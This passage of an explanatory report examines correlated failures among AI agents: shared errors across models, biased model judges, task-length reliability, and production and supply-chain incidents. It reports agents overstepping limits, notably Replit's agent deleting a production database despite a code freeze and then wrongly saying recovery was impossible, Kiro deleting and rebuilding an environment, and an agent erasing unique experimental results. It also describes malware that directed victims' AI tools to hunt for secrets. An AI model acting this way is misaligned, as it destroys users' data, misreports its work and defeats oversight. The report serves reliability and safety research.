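However, an academic study, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), reached a similar result on much the same data that Kim and colleagues had used. Jo, Garg and Raghavan fitted a difficulty to every answer option, so that a tempting wrong option counted as hard to reject. The correlations that remained after this adjustment were much smaller than in the earlier work, and some were slightly negative. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan helped to introduce the idea of algorithmic monoculture, so the criticism comes partly from people who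 had argued that models are too alike.

Jo and colleagues had to estimate the difficulty of questions from the models' answers, so they don't conclude that the models are independent. If every model in a sample shares a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed unrelated, but the similarity among them reappeared when models from other companies were added. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. On the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to their developers than to the subjects they were good at, which Jo and colleagues took as evidence of some real monoculture. They could not determine whether the same was true for Helm.

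Goel and colleagues had also checked for the effect of difficulty and concluded that it explained little. They sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that average similarity was nearly the same at every level, rising slightly for the hardest questions. This is evidence that hard questions alone don't explain why more capable models are more similar. It doesn't show how much agreement would remain after allowing each question and each wrong option its own difficulty, as the other two studies did. Those newer studies are the better guide to the overall level of agreement, and they suggest that difficulty accounts for much of it.

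The risk of joint failure, though, is the same whether the agents' failures are correlated because of task difficulty or because of shared training. Suppose 95% of tasks are so easy that no agent ever fails, and on the other 5% each agent fails a fifth of the time, independently of the others. Each agent fails on 1% of tasks overall. Two agents fail together on 0.2% of tasks, which is 20 times the rate expected if their failures were unrelated, and the correlation is 0.19. Adjusting for difficulty would remove all of this correlation. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts a similar argument that Eckhardt and Lee made about ordinary software decades ago. Separate teams can still fail together because they work from the same specification, parts of which are easy to misread.

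The remedy does depend on why the models make the same mistake. If a question is hard for every model, a second supplier won't help much, but an organisation may be able to recognise such cases in advance and send them to a person. If the models all make a mistake that people wouldn't, a person may spot it easily but has no warning that it is coming. An adjustment based on ordinary questions can't be used to predict what happens when every model receives the same misleading input. In one of Zinner's experiments, instructions that conflicted in meaning made joint failure 4.3 times as common. The test was deliberately severe and doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

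### When one model checks another

Many organisations use one model to check another's work because people are too slow and expensive to review everything. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when the two models share a mistake and the checker approves it, the result looks just like a system working as intended, because several agents have examined the work and all agree.

Kim and colleagues used one model at a time as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was mistaken. The overrating was often worse for models from the judge's own company.

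Goel and colleagues found the same kind of bias when models judged free-text answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after controlling for accuracy. Having a similar model from another company judge a model's answers, instead of the model itself, therefore removes only part of the bias.

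A common response is to use a panel of judges and take a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on a task where chance would almost never lead all nine to make a mistake on the same item. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges that chose the better of two answers, and found that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for products in online shops. Using the formula for the effective number of independent agents, these panels are worth far less than their size suggests:

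| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Limit with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

In the product-labelling study, the correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Mixing families helps, but at a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about three independent ones. The study's panel still did better than any of its members alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixed-family juries did worse than they would have if their members had voted independently.

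These figures improve the earlier estimate for fleets of agents, which assumed a correlation of 0.5 within a provider and none between providers. With correlations of 0.53 within a provider and 0.34 between providers, and the same revenue shares, the average correlation would be about 0.38 rather than 0.1. A thousand agents would then be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. This estimate applies only if all the agents handle the same cases, as the judges did, but real agents usually work on different ones.

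*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested how well models check work in a more realistic setting. Three models judged whether patches worked, and their verdicts were compared with the results of the benchmark's own tests. The patches were written by 35 coding agents for 250 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. For the median agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of the patches that had failed the tests, while GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. On the same tasks, the judges were 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to accept a failed patch from an agent in the top half of the performance ranking than from one in the bottom half.

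The judges and the agents may have had the same blind spots, but there are other possible explanations. A strong agent's failed patch may be nearly right, which makes its flaws harder to spot, and the tests sometimes reject patches that work. Either way, a company that upgrades its coding agent without changing the checker may get fewer bad patches but catch a smaller share of them. Running the software's tests is a more independent check than asking another model, because the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

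### Limits on reducing shared errors

Developers could try to make models err differently. Cohen and colleagues showed that classifiers' joint errors shrink rapidly when the classifiers learn from separate data. They also worked out how far models can be made to err differently when they share a single dataset.

Their lower bound on the data needed uses the earlier example of a rare group missing from the shared sample. Suppose the group makes up a share *p* of the population, and a normal training sample has 1/*p* people and so contains one member of the group on average. The chance that a sample *t* times as large contains none is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*p*), which is close to *e*^(−*t*) when *p* is small. To bring this chance below γ, *t* must be at least ln(1/γ). That means about 4.6 times as much data for a 1% chance and 13.8 times for a one-in-a-million chance.

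They also identified a condition under which retraining on the same data helps. A training method is replicable if, given the same random seed, it usually produces the same model from different samples of data. The model's errors then depend mostly on the seed, which the developer can easily change, and little on the particular sample. If the developer trains *k* models on the same data with different seeds, the chance that all of them fail on a given input falls exponentially with *k*, provided that a single model usually gets that input right.

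Nobody has shown that training large language models is replicable in this sense, and training several from scratch would be extremely expensive. The lower bound still illustrates a difficulty in making models diverse. The leading companies all train on much of the public internet, so if it contains few examples of some situation, their models may all handle it badly.

### Evidence from programs and agent tasks

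Answers to test questions are only indirect evidence about agents acting in live systems. An agent can notice an error message and try again, which a model answering a multiple-choice question can't do. An agent can also make mistakes that aren't possible on such a test, such as deleting the wrong file. Models taking a test all get the same questions, whereas agents at different companies usually have different tasks. Shared weaknesses cause simultaneous failures only if many agents encounter the same hard case at once, as they might after a change to a widely used website.

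Studies of code come somewhat closer to real work, since programs written by different models can run side by side on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, then let groups of programs vote on each output. With five programs, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model. The researchers also inspected the code by hand and found that programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

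Ron and colleagues used complete coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. In the original, 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models, and each model wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed a first round of 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most of the errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

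They also tested every possible group of three programs with a majority vote. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three on 131, so voting removed about two thirds of the failures. By their figures, however, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs if the programs had failed independently. More than two thirds of the groups never failed, and the average improvement came entirely from them. The rest failed on about 416 inputs each, slightly more than the average single program. These totals are what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs failed on almost exactly the same inputs. In any group with at least two of those programs, their shared wrong answer would win the majority, while nearly every other group would avoid failure.

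There is less evidence on agents that carry out long tasks with tools. *DeployBench* (2026) tested agents built on five models at setting up research software so that a specified experiment would run. All five failed on 19 tasks, and some but not all failed on another 31. The study didn't adjust for chance, but its totals permit a rough check. There were 181 failed runs. If each model tried each task once and the models failed independently, that many failures would have led to all five failing on at most about ten tasks. The tasks that every model failed also combined more kinds of problem than the others, so difficulty probably explains part of the excess. In 55% of the failed runs, the software passed a general check and seemed ready, but failed a test written for that particular experiment.

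## Errors that build up over long tasks and reach production systems

An agent that works alone for hours can make a mistake early and base the rest of its work on that mistake. Usually this spoils one task for one user. The damage could be wider if many copies of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks and some of them have permission to change systems that customers rely on.

### How success falls with the length of a task

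Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *r*, given that the earlier steps were right, and that a single mistake ruins the task. If *r* is the same at every step, the chance of completing a task of *H* steps is

success = *r*ᴴ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, and its chance of success falls below half once a task reaches 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it completes the 100-step task 90% of the time. To complete it 99% of the time, it would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

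It is hard to say how many steps a task has, since one agent may fix a bug with three commands and another with thirty. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord avoided this problem by measuring a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed data from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks of known human length. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work is always the same if it hasn't failed yet. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

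*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *T*₅₀ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the half-life. An agent with a half-life of eight hours would therefore reach 99% reliability only on tasks of seven minutes or less. The best model in METR's tests at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given how noisy the data were.

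### Why the formula fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly

The fit was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For a half-life equal to that 50% horizon, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. It also predicts a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks, so the model's 20% failure rate at that length was about three times the predicted 6%.

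Part of the mismatch may come from the way METR calculates horizons. It fits one S-shaped logistic curve to an agent's results on tasks of all lengths and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off it. In a statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR attributes the gap to an unusually flat curve. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both maximum corrections to Opus 4.5 gives a 50% horizon of 188 minutes and an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to Ord's prediction. The two maximums may come from different models, so the choice of curve probably couldn't explain more than this.

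The hazard rate may also change during a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which medical researchers use to model survival. In terms of the half-life, it is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the same as Ord's formula. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models failed less often overall, but *k* showed no clear trend. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

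The choice between the two formulas matters most for high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, they give:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |

Even with a falling hazard, the predicted ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.15, well above the 0.09 for Opus 4.5. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k*, which would have explained its figures, but its estimated *k* was similar to that of other models. He said he was "pretty puzzled" and suggested that the data for any one model may be too noisy.

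The Weibull curve is not clearly better than METR's either, since each was the better fit for seven of 14 models. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull curve implies a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's does. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR's data therefore show fairly well which tasks an agent completes half the time, but they give little information about which tasks it completes 99 times in 100, which a company needs to know if it lets an agent change live systems.

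### Hard tasks or unlucky steps

The average hazard rate can fall even if agents don't become more careful as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Agents fail early on the hard ones, so those still working after an hour are mostly on easier tasks, and the average falls even if the hazard rate is constant within each task.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* extends this idea by treating a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of *T*₅₀ completes a task of length *t* with probability *T*₅₀/(*T*₅₀ + *t*). The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not Opus 4.5. In this account, long tasks are hard more because they contain something difficult than because they give the agent more chances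 to make a mistake.

Repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that difficulty explains a good deal of whether an agent succeeds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success depended only on independent luck at each step, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results.

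Suppose two copies of GPT-5 attempt the same task from this group, and each succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Each copy fails on 50% of tasks overall. Both fail on 42%, compared with 25% if their failures were unrelated, which gives a correlation of 0.67. By the formula for the effective number of independent agents, any number of copies working on the same task would be equivalent to at most about one and a half independent agents. The real correlation is probably a little lower, because METR runs each task only six times, and some of the tasks it lists as always solved may be ones that GPT-5 nearly always solves. Copies working on unrelated tasks would not show this correlation.

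### The latest horizons and their limits

METR's estimates have risen quickly since, though they depend heavily on which tasks are included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which raised the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 by 11% and that of GPT-5 by 55%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the set has too few tasks of that length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, mostly because the model scored highly on one public group of machine-learning tasks.

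METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. It does expect the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as horizons at other success rates. If so, under Ord's original formula, horizons must double about six times before agents succeed 99% of the time on tasks they now complete half the time. That would take three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, and two years if they double every four.

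The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A 16-hour horizon refers to work that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long an agent can safely run unattended. Agents typically work several times faster than people, so they can do a lot of damage in a short time.

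### What happens after the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs from three benchmarks to see how agents fail step by step. The tasks were fixing software bugs, working in a computer terminal and analysing biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, meaning a decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led away from a solution.

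After a first mistake, the agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. Errors were also more common after a wrong step than after a correct one, at 40.4% versus 3.0% of steps in software engineering and 58.1% versus 5.3% in terminal work.

These results contradict the assumption that every mistake is fatal, but they also show that errors on successive steps are far from independent. Based on the software figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in a long run. If those errors were independent, an agent would complete 28 steps, the average length of these runs, without a mistake 25% of the time. Because the errors cluster, it would do so 43% of the time. For a given average error rate, clustering produces more flawless runs and more runs that go badly wrong.

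Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that correlated errors make success fall faster with task length than the formula *r*ᴴ predicts, but their data don't support this as a general rule. They gave ten openly available models 396 tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to more than two hours. Average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. They report that two of the models did worse than the formula predicted. But eight of the ten did better than predicted on long tasks, assuming, as they did, that a long task of 30 to 120 minutes is equivalent to four short ones.

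In the same experiment, tasks that would take a person about the same time could need very different numbers of steps. Some document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while coding tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. With partial credit for unfinished work, the average score on document tasks fell from 0.74 in the shortest group to 0.71 in the longest, while the average on coding tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

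*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a much steeper decline. Nine models had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. Seven always succeeded with two links, but with sixteen, the best succeeded a third of the time and four never succeeded. These results are a poor guide to current agents because the nine included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also unreliable because they are inconsistent. They start from an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and put success over eight steps at 42%, but 0.61 to the eighth power is only 2%. No single value of *r* gives both 42% over eight steps and the 24% that Mittal projects over a hundred.

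Mittal also found that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last. This and Hamilton's falling hazard rate could both be true, because a hazard rate counts only the first failure, whereas the share of correct steps presumably includes the mistakes that follow from it. Early mistakes that lead to more mistakes would lower that share even if runs that had gone well so far were becoming less likely to fail.

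In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Long runs often end either well or very badly, so in their view a gentler decline isn't the right alternative. In Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear link to the agent filling its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once.

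In about 43% of Rahman and colleagues' failed runs, problems accumulated gradually with no single turning point. The environment also made a large difference to whether agents recovered. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had less feedback to guide a repair. *r* therefore depends partly on the agent's surroundings, and a company can raise it by adding good tests.

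### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

These problems might shrink quickly if more accurate models also behaved more consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested that idea on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The study used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. It included only the 26 τ-bench tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors.

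They defined twelve measures and grouped them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of them, outcome consistency, measures how consistently an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. An agent with success rate *p* on a task scores (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Each agent attempted every task five times, and the team turned off deliberate randomness in word choice for models that allowed it.

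Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models estimated their chance of success more accurately on average, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. This is a problem if a company relies on an agent to ask for help when it is unsure.

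Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data. They were more sensitive to changes in the wording of the instructions, even when the meaning stayed the same. The newest models broke the rules of the task far less often than older ones. Most violations were minor, and the most common were incorrect charges and refunds.

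The overall score depends on how the researchers weighted the measures, and they note that two benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what agents do. The outcome consistency measure also has a drawback for studying correlated failure, because an agent that fails a certain task every time scores 1, and so would all of its copies. Consistency makes a single agent easier to test and trust, but it can also mean that every copy fails on the same input.

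### When an agent damages a live system

An agent can complete a task and still do harm along the way. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs. All were unnecessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run that the benchmark counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of weeks of experimental results. At most 2.6% of runs contained an unsafe action, but people would hardly accept that rate for work on a live system.

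In a similar case in July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds software from a user's description, deleted a customer's production (live) database although its instructions forbade this, as Rabanser and colleagues mention. The customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company said it would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones.

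In the best-known case at a large company, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025, according to a February 2026 Financial Times report. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let the agent make changes, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

Amazon denied that AI was at fault. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro by default requests approval before acting, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China, and that computing, storage and database services kept running. Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

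The two accounts disagree more about what to call the cause than about what happened. The deletion apparently required both an agent that chose a drastic repair and permissions that allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same, but one incident can't show whether a person would have done so as often. The distinction matters for correlated failure because every copy of a model shares its tendency to choose drastic repairs, whereas one engineer's excessive permissions are a local problem.

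A second dispute followed in March 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called its retail engineers to a meeting about a series of outages and that a briefing note had listed changes made with generative AI among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. It said that in that incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal document. If so, the tool may have worked much as intended, and the error came from a document that other people and agents at the company could also have consulted.

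All of these incidents were limited, and cases that reach the newspapers can't show how often agents damage live systems. Broader data are more encouraging. According to a July 2026 report by He and colleagues, AI had doubled developers' output while the revert rate, the share of changes that developers later undo, stayed flat. This suggests that AI-assisted changes aren't generally much worse than others. But a flat rate on twice the output means twice as many reverts. A company that used to undo 20 of 1,000 changes a week would now undo 40 of 2,000. The rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, and it doesn't distinguish between undoing a change that introduced a spelling mistake and undoing one that deleted a database.

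### Human review as a bottleneck

To guard against such mistakes, many companies rely mainly on a person who checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this review is why coding assistants became popular despite their imperfect reliability. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be a useful assistant if someone reviews its output, but it would be unacceptable working alone.

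Reviewers' time doesn't grow with the agents' output. Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a week at 15 minutes each, which takes 25 hours. If AI doubles the number of changes, the team must find another 25 hours or cut each review to seven and a half minutes. Approving every action as it happens takes even more attention. Terminal runs in Rahman and colleagues' data averaged 33 steps, so someone who oversees 20 such runs a day would have to give about 660 approvals, which would take nearly two hours at ten seconds each. People might understandably start approving actions without reading them, or give the agent broader permissions to stop the requests.

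Reviewing only the end of a run is quicker but unreliable, because the last step looked correct on its own in 84% of the failed software and terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues used six leading models as judges, and the best found the first mistake in only 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. A much smaller model that they trained to locate mistakes did better. When they used it to choose among several attempts at each task, success on one terminal benchmark rose from 82% to 90%. This suggests that automated checking can improve, although it helps less if every company adopts the same checker.

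Requiring human approval only before dangerous actions depends on recognising them, which can be hard. A search for suspicious patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions in the same data. Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable. If an agent's credentials don't allow it to delete a production database or access the backups, a reviewer doesn't have to notice the attempt. Replit's separation of databases works this way, while Amazon's peer review still relies on a second person having time to look carefully.

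### When separate failures would become correlated

The Replit and Kiro incidents each affected one organisation's systems on one day. For many such failures to happen together, the agents would need to run on the same model or on models with the same weakness, be doing the same kind of task, and hold permissions that let them do the same damage. Something would also have to trigger the failure in all of them at about the same time.

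Agents at different companies often already meet the first three conditions. Most run on a few families of models, and many maintain code, databases or cloud accounts with similar tools. A shared trigger is rarer. Replit's agent deleted the database in the middle of one customer's project, and Kiro was repairing one environment. Other copies of these agents were in different situations at the time.

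An update to the model, a change in a widely used tool or a compromised software package could cause many agents to fail together. Most models in the Princeton tests coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, which is somewhat reassuring, but the tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Sensitivity to wording may be the greater concern, because a supplier can change the standing instructions for all of its customers' agents at once. Anthropic did this in April 2026, and its request for shorter answers made Claude Code's work worse.

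To see how much the trigger matters, suppose 10,000 companies use the same agent with permission to delete files. Each company's disk fills up once a year, and the agent responds by deleting something important 1% of the time on average. If the disks fill up at different times, about 100 companies lose data over the year, or about two a week, and each can get help from its suppliers. If a faulty update fills every disk on the same night, the expected number is still 100, but those companies all lose data at once.

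The number that night could be very different from 100, because the 1% is an average over many situations and the update puts every agent in nearly the same one. GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If agents respond to a full disk with similar consistency, the update might cause almost no deletions or thousands.

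## Coding agents and shared software packages

Most software relies on packages, which are ready-made code that other people have published. Python programmers usually get them from the Python Package Index (PyPI) and JavaScript programmers from npm. Together, the two public registries list about five million packages, and a single command installs any of them. Many packages depend on others, which the installer fetches automatically, so a developer who asks for one package may receive many more without choosing them. A single fault in a popular package can therefore cause failures in thousands of organisations.

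Neither registry reviews first-time uploads, and some packages run code during installation. That code can usually read whatever the person or agent installing the package can read, including passwords and access tokens for the company's code and cloud accounts.

A coding agent can make a compromised package spread faster because it may choose, install and run the package within seconds. A developer might notice an odd name or hear about the compromise before installing it. If a registry removes a malicious package after two hours, this protects a developer who has not yet installed it, but it is too late for an agent that installed it immediately. It is unclear how much agents add to the risk, since build servers (machines that assemble and test software automatically) have installed packages unattended for years.

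### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An agent that tries to install one normally gets an error message. But if an attacker has registered the name and published malware under it, the agent installs the malware. Security researchers call this attack "slopsquatting".

In the best-known measurement of how often models invent package names, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), the study found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

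Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so in April 2026 Churilov put the same kinds of programming questions to five newer ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Across 199,840 answers, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, depending on the model. The best 2024 model's rate was 3.59%, so the leading commercial models had barely improved. DeepSeek's open model, however, was now about as accurate as the others.

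These errors are dangerous because models repeat them. If a model invented a new name every time, an attacker would have to register thousands of names to catch one victim. The study found 2,282 false names, 104 of which all five models invented. Registering those 104 would cover 42% of the times that a model mentioned a false name, while registering 104 of the others at random would cover less than 3%. Agents from several companies therefore share the same weakness.

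Not all 104 names are available to attackers, because four belong to a namespace that an existing organisation controls and PyPI's rules block some others. Churilov suggests that models may learn a wrong name from the same tutorials, or apply a real naming convention to packages that don't follow it. In either case, one company could correct its own model without changing anyone else's.

There is little sign so far that attackers are exploiting this on a large scale. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malware before the registries removed it. The list of shared names was accidentally public for six months. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison could only have detected a rise from about 1% to more than 10%.

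Churilov works independently and has corrected the study several times. An earlier version reported 127 shared names, partly because it counted some correct code as errors. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low.

The study tested single answers, but an agent can look up a package before installing it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that supplying models with retrieved information cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some of the eight models tested were very small, which explains the high starting rate. Checking whether a package exists stops helping once an attacker registers the invented name, so the agent also needs evidence that the package is trustworthy, such as its age or publisher.

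### Malware in trusted packages

Attackers have done much more damage by taking over packages that people already use. By the end of October 2025, three such campaigns had compromised more than 500 npm packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025).

One of the best-documented attacks on a shared package began on 26 August 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software with about 6 million installs a week. According to the maintainers' own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the attackers exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows to get a publishing token, the credential for releasing new versions. A security researcher had publicly warned about the flaw five days earlier, and the maintainers had tried to remove it but left the old workflow accessible.

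The first malicious version appeared at 6:32 in the evening and the first public alert at 8:30, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. npm removed the affected versions at 10:44, a little over four hours after the attack began. Nx's extension for a popular code editor had installed the malicious versions automatically, so some victims received them without asking for an update.

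The malware collected tokens and other secrets and posted them publicly through the victims' own GitHub accounts. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, found that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked this way. Two days later, attackers began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. They exposed more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations.

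The malware also prompted victims' AI tools (Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q) to find more files worth stealing. About half of the victims had at least one of these tools, but the attempt succeeded in less than a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default restrictions stopped a similar share of Gemini's runs. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. The attackers obtained over 20,000 files this way, but Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in them. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* concludes that the attackers would have done better without AI.

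In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that many programs use to connect to language models. They had obtained its publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner they had compromised earlier. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. In that time, the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads.

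LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute. PyPI calculated that 40% to 50% of them fetched the newest version automatically instead of a fixed, or "pinned", version. Willison (2026) notes in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the second of the two malicious versions was enough to trigger the theft. The number of victims is unknown but probably well below 119,000, because one build server may download the same package many times a day.

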